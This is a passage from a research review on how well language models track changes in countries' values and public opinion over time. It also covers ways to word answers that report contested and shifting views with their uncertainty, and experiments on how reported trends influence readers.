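| Stable | Path shorter than 0.13 units per decade | Colombia, Cyprus, Philippines, Russia |
| Directional | Whole straightness interval above 0.7 | Brazil, Canada, Germany, Kyrgyzstan, Netherlands, Romania, Serbia, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
| Reversing | Whole interval below 0.5, and two further checks | India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea, Zimbabwe |
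| Ambiguous | All others | 20 countries, including China, Nigeria and the United States |

The further checks were needed because a right-angled turn also lowers straightness. To count as reversing, a path had to turn by roughly 120° or more, where 180° means going straight back, and also bend on a second pair of value scales, which Christian Welzel had built separately. Vietnam's path was almost straight on Welzel's scales, so Vietnam moved to the ambiguous class.

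Raising the limit for "stable" from 0.13 to 0.16 units would make at least twelve countries stable instead of four. Japan and three of the directional countries would be among them.

### Measuring direction, rate, timing and reversals

To compare direction, the researchers drew an arrow from a country's first surveyed position to its last, did the same for the model, and took the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To compare rate, they divided the length of the model's arrow by the length of the survey's.

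A model that has learned only the general trend can score misleadingly well on both measures. Nearly all the countries drifted towards secular-rational and self-expression values, so a model could score well on direction by moving every country that way.

The timing test deals with this by checking each period between waves separately. For example, a country might move 0.10 units towards secular-rational values between 2005 and 2012, then 0.10 towards self-expression between 2012 and 2018. A model that moves it 0.05 along both axes in each period ends in exactly the right place and scores 1 for both overall direction and rate, but each step is 45° off, so its average cosine is 0.71. A second model moves the country 0.05 towards secular-rational values in the first period and 0.05 towards self-expression in the second. Its rate is only 0.5, but both steps are in the right direction, so its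 average cosine is 1.

The researchers then shuffled each model's steps across the periods. In the invented example, swapping the first model's steps changes nothing because they are identical, but swapping the second model's steps cuts its average cosine from 1 to 0. The *timing signal* is the average cosine in the true order minus the average after shuffling, so it rewards a model only for moving a country in the right direction at the right time.

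For reversals, the researchers found the wave at which the surveyed path turned most sharply. They counted a model as reproducing the reversal if its path turned by at least 120° at that wave and the combined length of its steps just before and after the turn was at least half that of the same steps in the surveyed path. Without the length condition, a tiny back-and-forth movement could count as a reversal.

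### Accurate positions, partial movement

| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement error, country named | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.238 |
| Placement error, country and latest year named | 0.151 | 0.182 | 0.184 | 0.231 |
| Average lag without a year | 4.5 years | 7.0 years | 6.0 years | 4.7 years |
| Median share of real movement, directional countries | 56% | 45% | 58% | 68% |
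| Timing signal | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Reversals reproduced, out of 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so a model that placed every country there would have an average error of about 0.40. The four models had errors of 0.49 to 0.62 when the prompt named no country, and well below 0.40 when it named one. Their average error was lowest for Iran, at 0.09, and highest for Thailand, at 0.40. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst.

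It would still have been hard for a model to place countries more accurately than an old survey did. At least twelve of the countries moved less than 0.15 units per decade, or less than roughly 0.09 units in the six years that typically separate waves, which is smaller than every model's average placement error.

To measure the lag, the researchers gave each model a prompt that named the country but no year, found the survey wave closest to its answer, and counted the years between that wave and the latest one. They left out the four stable countries. On average, the models' answers fit recent waves better than old ones. Claude's average distance was 0.18 from the latest wave and 0.30 from the oldest.

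The lag can never be negative, so placement errors in any direction tend to increase it. A lag of seven years therefore doesn't show that Claude's picture of the world dates from seven years before the survey. Picking a wave at random for each of the 36 countries would give an average lag of 1.2 waves, compared with 0.97 for Claude and 0.67 for Gemini. The latest wave was closest for 36% of countries with Claude and 58% with Qwen, compared with 30% for random picks.

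Outdated information alone is also a poor explanation for the direction of the errors. Most countries were moving towards self-expression, so outdated information would place them not far enough in that direction, but Claude, GPT-5.5 and Qwen placed them too far. On the other axis, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini did place countries too close to the traditional end, as outdated information would.

*ChronoCulture* found a similarly weak preference for the present in six other models, whose undated answers were closest to the newest survey in 46–48% of cases. On questions with exactly two survey years, Llama-3.3-70B's undated answers were closer to the newer survey 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

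The models moved 83–92% of the 36 countries in broadly the right direction (within 90° of the real movement) and 50–69% within 45°. In the ten directional countries, where the rate is easiest to interpret, all four models moved too little. Claude moved at 45% of the real rate (interval 28–62%) and Qwen at 68% (44–79%), so the evidence that the models undershot is much stronger than the evidence for ranking them.

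Claude also placed countries too close together on the traditional axis, with 65% of the real spread. A model that shrinks all differences will shrink changes too. This can't be the full explanation, because Gemini and GPT-5.5 spread the countries about as widely as the survey does and still showed little more than half of the movement.

In the stable countries, the models overestimated change. The surveys recorded a median movement of 0.097 units, while the models' medians ranged from 0.113 to 0.170. With just four countries, this is only weak evidence that models apply a general trend to countries that don't follow it.

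**Timing.** Gemini's signal was clearly above zero and Claude's was just above it. GPT-5.5's and Qwen's were indistinguishable from zero, although Qwen had the best rate. The test has little power for countries with three waves because there are only two steps to swap. Among the 14 countries with four waves, the signals for Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.5 were larger (0.20, 0.16 and 0.10) and all above zero, while Qwen's was not. But only Gemini's signal stayed above zero without the nine countries with missing questions, and dropping Iraq alone made Claude's uncertain.

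Four models were each tested on six countries whose responses had reversed direction, giving 24 cases. The models' paths turned sharply in seven cases, and in four of those they also moved far enough: Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned by 150° at the right wave but covered only 19% of the real distance. For South Korea, all four models covered at least 64% of the distance, but none turned sharply.

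Even seven sharp turns aren't much evidence of knowledge, because steps in random directions would turn by 120° or more a third of the time, or in about eight of 24 cases. The comparison isn't exact, since models that mostly drift one way should turn less often than random steps. A better comparison would count how often each model turned sharply in the ten directional countries, where it should not have. Two of the four successes also depend on Japan, which would count as stable under the higher limit.

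Naming the latest survey year changed the average placement error by less than 0.01 for every model. This is weak evidence that the models fail to track change, because a prompt without a year already suggests the present, but it does show that adding the date doesn't correct a model's errors about current opinion. *ChronoCulture* also tested older years, and found that naming one reduced the Wasserstein distance by about 0.03 where opinion had since shifted by 0.20 or more. For shifts below 0.10, naming either year made the answers slightly worse on average.

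These results don't prove that the models lack the missing history, because, as Daryani and colleagues point out, a model may hold information that a simple instruction doesn't bring out. Their prompts asked only for numbers, and each year had its own prompt, so a model never had to compare 2006 with 2018 or explain what happened in between. A prompt that asked for both years together might do better. The study's prompts are still a fair test for a user who types a short question with a date in it.

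### From positions to whole distributions

Daryani and colleagues collected distributions but scored positions, which depend only on means. If a country polarises while its mean stays the same, a model could miss the change without lowering its score.

*ChronoCulture* uses response distributions to score how well a model tracks the direction and rate of change. It covers 408 questions and 72 countries, using the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, which repeats its topics about once a decade. For each pair of years, it calculates the change in every cumulative share for the survey and for the model. It measures direction by the cosine between the two lists of changes. For rate, it divides the Wasserstein distance between the model's distributions for the two years by the distance between the survey's.

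In the running example, the surveyed cumulative shares changed by +5, +6 and 0 points. Suppose a model predicts 17, 28, 34 and 21% for 2012 and its usual 18, 30, 32 and 20% for 2018. Its cumulative shares change by +1, +3 and +1. The cosine is 0.89 and the rate is 5/11, or 0.45, so the predicted change is in roughly the right direction but less than half as large as the surveyed change. The model's snapshot scores, 0.963 for 2012 and 0.970 for 2018, don't show this shortfall.

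The table shows the range across the study's six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3. The last two columns exclude cases where a model gave the same answer for both years.

| Surveyed shift | Same answer for both years | Median rate | Median cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03–0.10 | 16–56% | 0.60–0.95 | 0.21–0.50 |
| 0.10–0.20 | 12–46% | 0.38–0.50 | 0.71–0.88 |
| 0.20 or more | 10–33% | 0.26–0.40 | 0.84–0.92 |

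The rates and cosines in the first row show that, for small shifts, the models moved nearly the right distance but often in the wrong direction. They also changed their answers by more than 0.03 in 30–36% of the pairs where opinion had been stable. Sampling error alone can produce a shift of about 0.03 with 500 respondents per survey.

A model can match the surveys more often by ignoring the date. When the researchers used each model's undated answer for both years, it came within 0.10 of both surveys in 48–68% of the pairs with small shifts, compared with 44–66% for the dated answers. The dated answers helped only for larger shifts. Where opinion had moved by 0.20 or more, they were close to both surveys in 10–20% of cases, while the undated answers never were.

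The models' accuracy on the direction of change also varied by subject. For shifts of at least 0.10, they got the direction right in 94% of cases on family questions but in only 45–52% on democracy, social inequality and work, which is about chance. Attitudes to family life have tended to liberalise over decades, while political attitudes go up and down with events, so a model that has learned only the general trend would probably show the same pattern.

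*ChronoCulture* compares two dates at a time, so it can't test timing or reversals. An evaluator could combine its measures with the shuffling test. As a proposal, the timing test would go like this:

1. Choose questions that a country's surveys asked in the same form in at least four waves. For each period between waves, calculate the changes in the cumulative shares for the survey and the model.
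2. Take the cosine for each period, and count it as zero if the model didn't change its answer. Otherwise a model that rarely moves is judged only on the cases in which it did.
3. Average the cosines, giving larger surveyed changes more weight so that sampling noise counts for less.
4. Shuffle the model's periods, using the same order for all of a country's questions, because opinions on related questions often move together. Subtract the shuffled average from the original one.
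5. Resample whole countries to get an interval for the result.

To test for reversals, the evaluator would measure the angle between a question's changes in one period and in the next. Suppose the running example's shares in 2024 are 18, 25, 31 and 26%. The cumulative shares rose by 5, 6 and 0 points in the previous period and have now fallen by 2, 3 and 1, which is a turn of 163°. The 3-point fall in agreement is within its margin of error, so the apparent reversal may be sampling error. The target should therefore list a reversal only if the turn stays above 120° in nearly all bootstrap samples. The evaluator should also count how many of the model's sharp turns are false alarms, on questions where opinion kept moving in the same direction.

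### Candidates' favourability, day by day

Value surveys come years apart, but pollsters measure politicians' popularity frequently. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compares answers that several models had given almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign with five polls from July to October. The prompt asked what percentages of voters would say they viewed Kamala Harris or Donald Trump favourably or unfavourably in the exit poll after the election.

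All nine model configurations with usable answers overestimated Harris's favourability. Their median was about 60%, which is 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put it above 80%. The errors for Trump were mostly smaller, at 5 to 10 points. Internet search didn't reliably correct these errors. Many models repeated the same figures for days, and GPT-4o never changed its answer for Trump. A version of Claude Sonnet with internet access changed its answer almost every day.

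This is good evidence that the models were wrong about the level of Harris's support, but weaker evidence about whether they tracked change. A model that is always 12 points too high can still follow every rise and fall, and giving the same estimate for a week may be right if opinion hasn't moved. The five polls came from five organisations and covered different populations, some all adults and others only registered or likely voters. Two of them, by ABC News/Ipsos and Quinnipiac, ran on the same days in August, and the models overestimated Trump's favourability compared with one poll and underestimated it compared with the other. With differences that large between pollsters, five polls can't establish a trend. The prompt also asked about a future exit poll, so a model could reasonably have predicted a change that current polls did not yet show.

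The models date from 2024, but newer ones have also had trouble with regular surveys. Giarimpampa and colleagues found that none of the models they tested meaningfully tracked year-to-year changes in security workers' answers. A stronger test with frequent polls would use one pollster's repeated question and ask the model how people would answer on the fieldwork dates. It would score changes separately from the level and compare the model with a forecast that repeats the previous poll, which is very hard to beat over a week or two.

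## Writing answers that say a view is contested and changing

Suppose a model answers the running example's question by choosing a response at random in proportion to the 2018 shares. Over many readers, its answers match the population's. But each reader sees only one answer, and a reader who sees "disagree" can't tell from it whether the country is divided or everybody disagrees.

A reader who asks the model the same question repeatedly learns how opinion is divided, but slowly. Five answers usually show that there are two sides, though all five fall on the same side about 7% of the time. The reader would have to ask 800 times to learn the rate of agreement as precisely as the survey measured it, and even then would not find out that agreement had risen since 2012. A model that reports opinion therefore has to describe the whole distribution in one answer.

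### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
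- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from whichever perspective the user or developer chooses.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is.

In the running example, an Overton-pluralistic model would present the case for the statement and the case against it. A steerable model could answer as a strong opponent would. A distributional model would give the random draws described above.

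The definitions don't specify how large a "significant swath" is. They also count an answer as *correct* if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. In a country where 92% agree, an answer could therefore leave out the other 8%, although someone asking about public opinion would want to know about them.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) found in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that alignment training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, moves models from distributional towards Overton pluralism. They asked the raw and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, a small model, 434 short questions on disputed subjects and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The raw model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides. The chat model's answers were also much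 more consistent across samples and about eleven times as long.

This is a gain for a single reader, but Lake and colleagues didn't compare the answers with any survey, so "both" may not reflect what people think. "Both" is also a poor answer to some of the 434 questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. The gain also depends on room to write, which a prompt for a one-letter answer doesn't give.

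OpenAI's published rules for its models also ask for a range of views. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two rules from an earlier version, which tell the model to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* describes a ban on steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives. On climate policy, for example, a model should give both economic and environmental arguments.

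The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it reorganises the guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the changes and judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the earlier rules on contested questions probably survive in some form.

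Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a testable standard. As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the approval rate should be the same on both sides. An answer could meet this standard, or OpenAI's older rules, without giving any percentages.

### What a list of views leaves out

The sentence "Some people in X agree with the statement and others disagree" was true in 2012 and in 2018, and it would also be true of a country where 92% agree.

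Measures of Overton pluralism don't necessarily penalise such a sentence. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the target as a set of viewpoints that people support or find defensible, and the score as the model's coverage of that set. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes OvertonBench, a benchmark that also measures coverage, using human judgments. A view that 8% of people hold and one that 46% hold can each count as one item.

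*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) also measures how prominent each topic is within the range of views. This measure would detect an answer that mentions one side only in passing. But a view's prominence in a text isn't the same as the share of people who hold it, and a rare view may need more explanation than a familiar one.

Sorensen and colleagues recognise that Overton pluralism can create false balance, and suggest stating how much support each answer has. Even that may not be enough if the answer also quotes someone from each side. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler told all participants exactly how many experts on a panel favoured each side. Some participants also read comments from two experts who disagreed. These participants' ratings distinguished less clearly between issues with and without a strong consensus, and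 they perceived less agreement in general. Koehler studied panels of experts, but a model that quotes one supporter and one opponent when a country is split 92–8 runs the same risk.

### Ranges and hedges

An answer that gives shares should also give their error. Developers might worry that this would make readers distrust the answer. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested for this effect in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

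In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a number about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only the estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. The second group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). Instead of a range, the third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal hedge. The drop for the range was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

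*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. They saw this figure alone, with a range of 10% to 34%, or with a verbal hedge.

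| Change compared with no uncertainty | 2020, range | 2020, hedge | 2023, range | 2023, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 | +0.17 | +0.38 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.26 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.12 |

The 2020 figures pool the four online experiments and are in standard deviations, while the 2023 figures are points on a seven-point scale. In both studies, the range had no clear effect on trust in the source.

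Readers should rely less on a number when they learn it is uncertain, so lower trust can be appropriate. The hedge is a problem because it lowers trust without telling readers how uncertain the number is.

Ranges have a weakness too, because readers may overlook them. Kerr and colleagues ran a second study with 2,309 people in the UK, using current and predicted daily deaths. The hedge again lowered trust in the number, by 0.25 standard deviations, and the range did not. But people who saw the range found the number no more uncertain than people who saw no range did. In the second of the 2020 experiments, halving or doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed. An answer should give the range and also say in plain words what follows from it, for example that the survey can't show which side is larger.

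The third experiment by van der Bles and colleagues is the most useful for reporting trends, because its article reported a change, a fall of 116,000 in UK unemployment. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not reduce trust in the number. Trust fell by about half a point when the article gave the range without the central figure, or wrote the error as ±99,000. The word "estimated" had no effect, even on how uncertain the number seemed. In the fourth experiment, on immigration, people responded to the formats in the same way whether they favoured or opposed it.

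### The running example as an answer

With these results in mind, a model can build its answer in six steps.

1. **Say who answered, and when.** The running example comes from 1,200 adults in 2018. Pew Research Center advises writers to give the date because opinion can change, and warns them not to mix populations. In early 2019, 69% of US adults used Facebook, and 51% of those users visited it several times a day. That is only 35% of all adults, so a writer who forgot the word "users" would be 16 points too high.
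2. **Give the split.** 46% agreed and 54% disagreed. If the answer adds that 20% agreed strongly and 25% disagreed strongly, a reader can work out all four shares by subtraction.
3. **Give the margin as a range around the central figure.** After rounding, the range for agreement is 43% to 49%. All of it lies below half, so the answer can say that a majority disagreed.
4. **Give the earlier figure with its date.** In 2012, 40% agreed.
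5. **Say how sure the rise is.** The difference is 6 points, with a range of 1 to 11. Allowing only for sampling error, the chance that agreement rose is about 99%, which justifies "very probably".
6. **Say where the data end.** The target contains no survey after 2018. The model shouldn't claim that no later survey exists, because the builder may have missed one.

The result takes fewer than 70 words (a real answer would also quote the statement):

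> In a 2018 survey of 1,200 adults in X, 46% agreed with the statement (range 43% to 49%) and 54% disagreed. 20% agreed strongly and 25% disagreed strongly. In 2012, 40% agreed. Agreement very probably rose between the surveys, by about 6 points (range 1 to 11). My data end in 2018, so I can't say how agreement has changed since.

Compare this with three shorter answers that a model might easily give.

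The sentence "People in X believe the statement" is wrong about the 54% who reject it. "People in X reject the statement" is right about the majority but leaves out the 46% who believe it. Generalizing like this also makes it easy to add a cultural explanation that the survey can't support, as when the model in the GlobalOpinionQA study attributed a view to Russians and explained it by Orthodox morality.

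"Views are mixed" is true, but would be equally true of a 70–30 split. It could also suggest that most individuals are ambivalent, when 45% of adults in the survey had strong views. A reader might also take it to mean that the survey was too small to give a clear result.

"X is becoming more accepting" uses the present tense for a change that the surveys last measured in 2018. It leaves out the level of agreement, so a reader could easily assume that most people now agree. The word "accepting" is also favorable to one side, and it may not fit the statement.

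### How readers take a reported change

Journalists often make the third kind of mistake. Larsen and Fazekas (2019), in *Transforming Stability into Change*, analysed all political polls in Denmark and more than 4,000 news articles about them. They found that journalists turned small and insignificant changes in the polls into stories about change.

Readers probably won't correct such errors themselves. In an experiment in *Coverage of Public Opinion Polls*, 495 readers noticed errors in stories about polls only when the errors were very frequent, and many judged stories with errors no differently from stories without them.

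The choice of number also matters. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* describes research by Urminsky and Shen, who found that people bet more on basketball games when a forecast gave a team's chance of winning than when it gave the expected margin. Similarly, an answer that gives only "a 99% chance that agreement rose" could make a small rise sound larger than "agreement rose by about 6 points" would, though both describe the same two surveys. Urminsky and Shen also warn that readers may see a district that splits 60–40 between two parties as more competitive than it is, which is another reason to give the percentages instead of calling a country "divided".

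Pollsters and editors have rules of thumb for reporting small differences. In the National Press Foundation's *After 2016 Surprises, Some Tips on Interpreting Polls*, Emily Swanson of the Associated Press advises reporters to describe a race as close or about even when the lead is within the margin of error. Local News Lab gives the example of a Virginia poll with a two-point lead and a 3.7-point margin of error, and gives similar advice on changes between polls.

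These rules need two adjustments for trends. First, a change has a larger margin than a single result (4.8 points in the running example, compared with 3.5), so a rise of four points would exceed the margin for a single result but not the margin for a change. Second, trends have no safe equivalent of "about even". When a fall is smaller than its margin, writing "opinion has not changed" would be as much of an overclaim as writing "support is slipping".

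The BBC experiment came close to testing how readers understand a change. The article said that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and one version added that the new figure could be anywhere between 3.7% and 4.1%. Readers of that version thought the figure slightly less certain but trusted it just as much. The survey didn't measure whether readers thought unemployment had really risen, which matters most for a trend.

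### Wording for six cases

The rules in this table therefore rest more on statistics than on evidence about readers. All the results are invented. Where the table gives no sample size, the effective sample is 800 per survey.

| Case | Result | Wording | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested and stable | 50% agree in 2012 and 2018, with 50,000 interviews each | "In 2018, 50% agreed and 50% disagreed, the same split as in 2012." | "People can't make up their minds." |
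| Contested and moving | 40% in 2012, 46% in 2018 | "In 2018, 46% agreed and 54% disagreed. Agreement very probably rose from 2012, when it was 40%." | "X is becoming more accepting." |
| Near-consensus and eroding | 97% in 2012, 92% in 2018, with 20,000 interviews each | "In 2018, 92% agreed and 8% disagreed. In 2012, 97% agreed." | "The consensus is collapsing." |
| Reversing | 40% in 2012, 52% in 2018, 41% in 2024 | "Agreement rose from 40% in 2012 to 52% in 2018, then fell to 41% in 2024." | "Agreement has barely changed since 2012." |
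| No clear trend | 46% in 2018, 43% in 2024 | "46% agreed in 2018 and 43% in 2024. The gap could be chance, so opinion may or may not have moved." | "Support is slipping." "Opinion is unchanged." |
| Too little data | 46% of 80 people in a minority, 2018 | "The survey reached only 80 members of this group, too few to show whether most of them agree." | "The group is divided." |

"Stable" and "no clear trend" are easy to confuse, but only "stable" means that the surveys rule out a meaningful change. Surveys with 50,000 interviews in each wave can do this, because the margin of error on the change is about 0.6 points, but surveys with an effective sample of 800 can't. If a builder defines "stable" as a change of less than 3 points, each wave needs an effective sample of at least about 2,100 to support that label, even if the two results are identical.

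When disagreement with a consensus view rises from 3 to 8%, saying that it "nearly tripled" is accurate, but without the percentages it would give a very misleading impression of the country. Koehler's result is also a good reason not to illustrate a 92–8 split with one quotation from each side.

When a trend reverses, the answer has to include the turning point. Here the first and last surveys differ by only one point, so comparing them alone would hide the change. "Agreement is falling" would also mislead, because the last survey can't show what happened after it.

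The builder should set the thresholds before looking at the results, so that the same evidence always gets the same label. One rule could be to call a view contested when the smaller side has at least a quarter of the population, and to assign a case only if at least 95% of the stored bootstrap or Dirichlet draws fit it. Ordinary software can then choose the case and pass it to the model with the figures. The model only has to write the sentence and doesn't have to classify a six-point rise as large or small.

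### When to leave the trend out

A one-sentence answer should prioritize the date and the split, as in "In 2018, 46% of adults in X agreed with the statement and 54% disagreed." This shows that the view is contested and that the figures are old. Adding "and agreement is rising" would mention the trend without giving its size or saying that it may not have continued.

A short answer should also leave the trend out when the uncertainty range for the change includes zero, when the surveys aren't comparable, or when the reader asked about a single year. Hearing that a view is spreading may influence what people do, so an answer should mention a trend only when there is some reason to.

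Even a short answer should include the trend if the reader asked about change, or if the latest figure alone would mislead. In the reversing country, "41% agreed in 2024" sounds like a settled minority view. Adding "down from 52% in 2018" shows that a majority of respondents agreed six years earlier.

### Testing an answer by reconstructing the survey

A good answer should let a reader recover the distribution from the text alone. The nearest existing measure is SelfReflect, which Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, created for a related problem. They wanted models to summarise all the answers they might have given to a factual question, for instance by saying that they are 75% sure that France's main city is Paris but that it could also be Toulouse or Marseille. SelfReflect scores such a summary as follows:

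1. Sample 50 answers to the question from the model.
2. Sample another answer and hide one of its words.
3. Have a second model predict the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers.
4. Measure the Wasserstein distance between the two predictions, and average it over many words and answers.

If the summary contains the same information as the 50 answers, the two predictions match and the distance is zero.

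SelfReflect can detect when a summary leaves out the share of each option. It scored a summary with percentages above a bare list of the same options in 83% of cases, while a language model that simply rated the summaries did so in only 38%. SelfReflect also agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.69 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). On multiple-choice questions, though, the language model's simple ratings ranked summaries with exact percentages more accurately than SelfReflect did.

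Kirchhof and colleagues also found that models were bad at describing their own range of answers directly. Asking for all the possibilities did no better overall than giving the single most likely answer. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5 72B listed several options for 36% of questions when its sampled answers contained only one. Sampling 10 or 20 answers and then summarising them worked better for nearly all the models. This suggests that a model writing about a population should use the target's figures rather than its own sense of how uncertain it is.

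SelfReflect measures whether a summary is faithful to the model's own distribution. If the model is wrong about a country, a faithful summary will be wrong too. For a cultural target, the comparison has to be with the survey. The following test is a proposal:

1. Give readers only the model's answer, with the country's name replaced by X so that they can't use what they already know.
2. Ask them to estimate the share of people who chose each option at the latest date.
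3. Ask for the lowest and highest plausible change since the earlier survey, and for a range for agreement today.
4. Score the shares by their Wasserstein distance from the survey. Score the change by how far the two limits are, on average, from those in the target.
5. Give a second group of readers no answer, and a third group the survey table itself. Their scores show how much the answer helped and how well it could have done.

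Here is how the shares might score for the running example, with invented guesses from readers:

| Answer | Reader's guess | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The full answer above | 20, 26, 29, 25% | 0 |
| "Views are mixed" | 25, 25, 25, 25% | 0.03 |
| "People in X believe the statement" | 40, 45, 10, 5% | 0.26 |

"Views are mixed" scores well here only because it implies an equal split, which happens to be close to this country's split of opinion. The test therefore needs many questions with different splits.

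The questions about change would expose the third faulty answer. A reader who learns only that X is becoming more accepting might guess a rise of 5 to 30 points, but the target range is 1 to 11. The lower limit is off by 4 points and the upper by 19, an average of 11.5. When asked about agreement today, readers of the full answer should give a range wider than 43% to 49%. If they don't, they have missed the warning that the data end in 2018.

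The score should always appear next to the answer's length. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that all 50 sampled answers pasted together would probably get an excellent SelfReflect score but would not be a useful summary. An answer that printed the whole survey table would have the same advantage in the reconstruction test.

A language model could replace the readers at much lower cost, but it should reconstruct the numbers, not judge whether the answer is balanced. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models write balanced answers on disputed questions but take sides when they act as judges. For example, they tended to choose "no" on whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, where the evidence is mixed. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends checking automated judges against people. Automated readers need the same check, because a model can easily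 copy "range 1 to 11" from a text, while many people seem to overlook it. If the model recovers the distribution and people don't, the answer contains the information but needs clearer wording.

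## What a reported trend does to readers, and whether a model should follow it

If a model reports that agreement in X rose from 40% to 46%, some readers may move towards agreement because other people did, even if they understand the report perfectly. Psychologists call information about how many people do something now a *static norm*, and information about how that number is changing a *dynamic norm*. The dynamic norm effect is the tendency to adopt a behaviour on hearing that it is spreading, even when most people don't yet do it.

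### The café experiment and later trials

Sparkman and Walton (2017), in *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative*, tested this in five experiments, four of them about eating less meat. In one, people queuing at a Stanford campus café read either that some people "limit how much meat they eat" or that some "are starting to limit" it. Of those who read "are starting to limit", 34% ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 17% of those who read "limit" and 21% of a control group (Stanford News, 2017).

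The online experiments suggested two reasons. Readers of the dynamic version expected people to eat less meat in future and conformed in advance, which Sparkman and Walton call *preconformity*. They also inferred that eating less meat mattered to other people.

A direct replication in Britain, *Dynamic Norms and Food Choice* (2021), found no effect. It gave 846 meat-eaters a static message, a dynamic message or no message, and asked them to rate their interest in eating less meat from 1 to 7. The original experiments had found differences of 0.60 to 0.78 between the dynamic and static messages. In Britain the averages were 3.64 and 3.68, with an interval for the difference of −0.34 to 0.27. One possible reason is that many participants already knew that meat-eating was falling, as 63% of people in a pilot survey did.

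In *Shifting norms, static behaviour*, Aldoh, Sparks and Harris (2024) tested the dynamic message again with 1,294 Britons and found no benefit, either immediately or a week later. In *A dynamic social norm messaging intervention to reduce meat consumption*, Çoker, Pechey and colleagues (2022) tested a dynamic message in 22 in-store restaurants. The estimated effect on the share of plant-based meals was almost exactly zero, with an interval of about 1.6 percentage points either way. However, staff often displayed the message inconsistently.

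*Testing the effect of a dynamic descriptive social norm message* (Çoker, Pechey and Jebb, 2025) reports a trial in which twelve workplace cafeterias displayed the message on banners, posters and floor stickers for eight weeks, while thirteen others did not. The estimated effect on meat-free sales was −2.2 points, with an interval of −7.3 to 2.9. Of 155 customers interviewed, 57% hadn't noticed the messages and only 2% recalled them correctly. The trial is therefore limited evidence about the effect of a model's answer, because someone who asks a model a question will normally read the reply.

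Other results are mixed. Regression to the Meat's *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a review on a specialist blog, found that most trials on meat detected no effect and that the effects detected were typically 1 to 2 points. In one restaurant, vegetarian orders fell by 3.7 points. In the most encouraging result, readers of opinion articles about the trend reported eating 7–9% less meat for at least five months. But the articles also described the benefits for health, animals and the climate, so the trend alone may not explain the change.

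*Unpacking Dynamic Norms* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff, 2026), a meta-analysis of 79 studies on environmental behaviour, provides the broadest evidence. It found overall correlations of 0.03 to 0.10 between receiving a dynamic message and the outcome. For a yes-or-no choice near an even split, with half the people receiving the message, that is a difference of 3 to 10 percentage points. The café result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. A sentence about a trend therefore plausibly has a small average effect, but it is unlikely to double the share of people who make a given choice.

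### From lunch to moral and political views

Opinions might change more easily than behaviour, because agreeing with a statement is easier than giving up a favourite meal. But people may hold moral views more firmly than their choice of lunch. Far fewer experiments have studied opinions than behaviour, and the results on opinions conflict.

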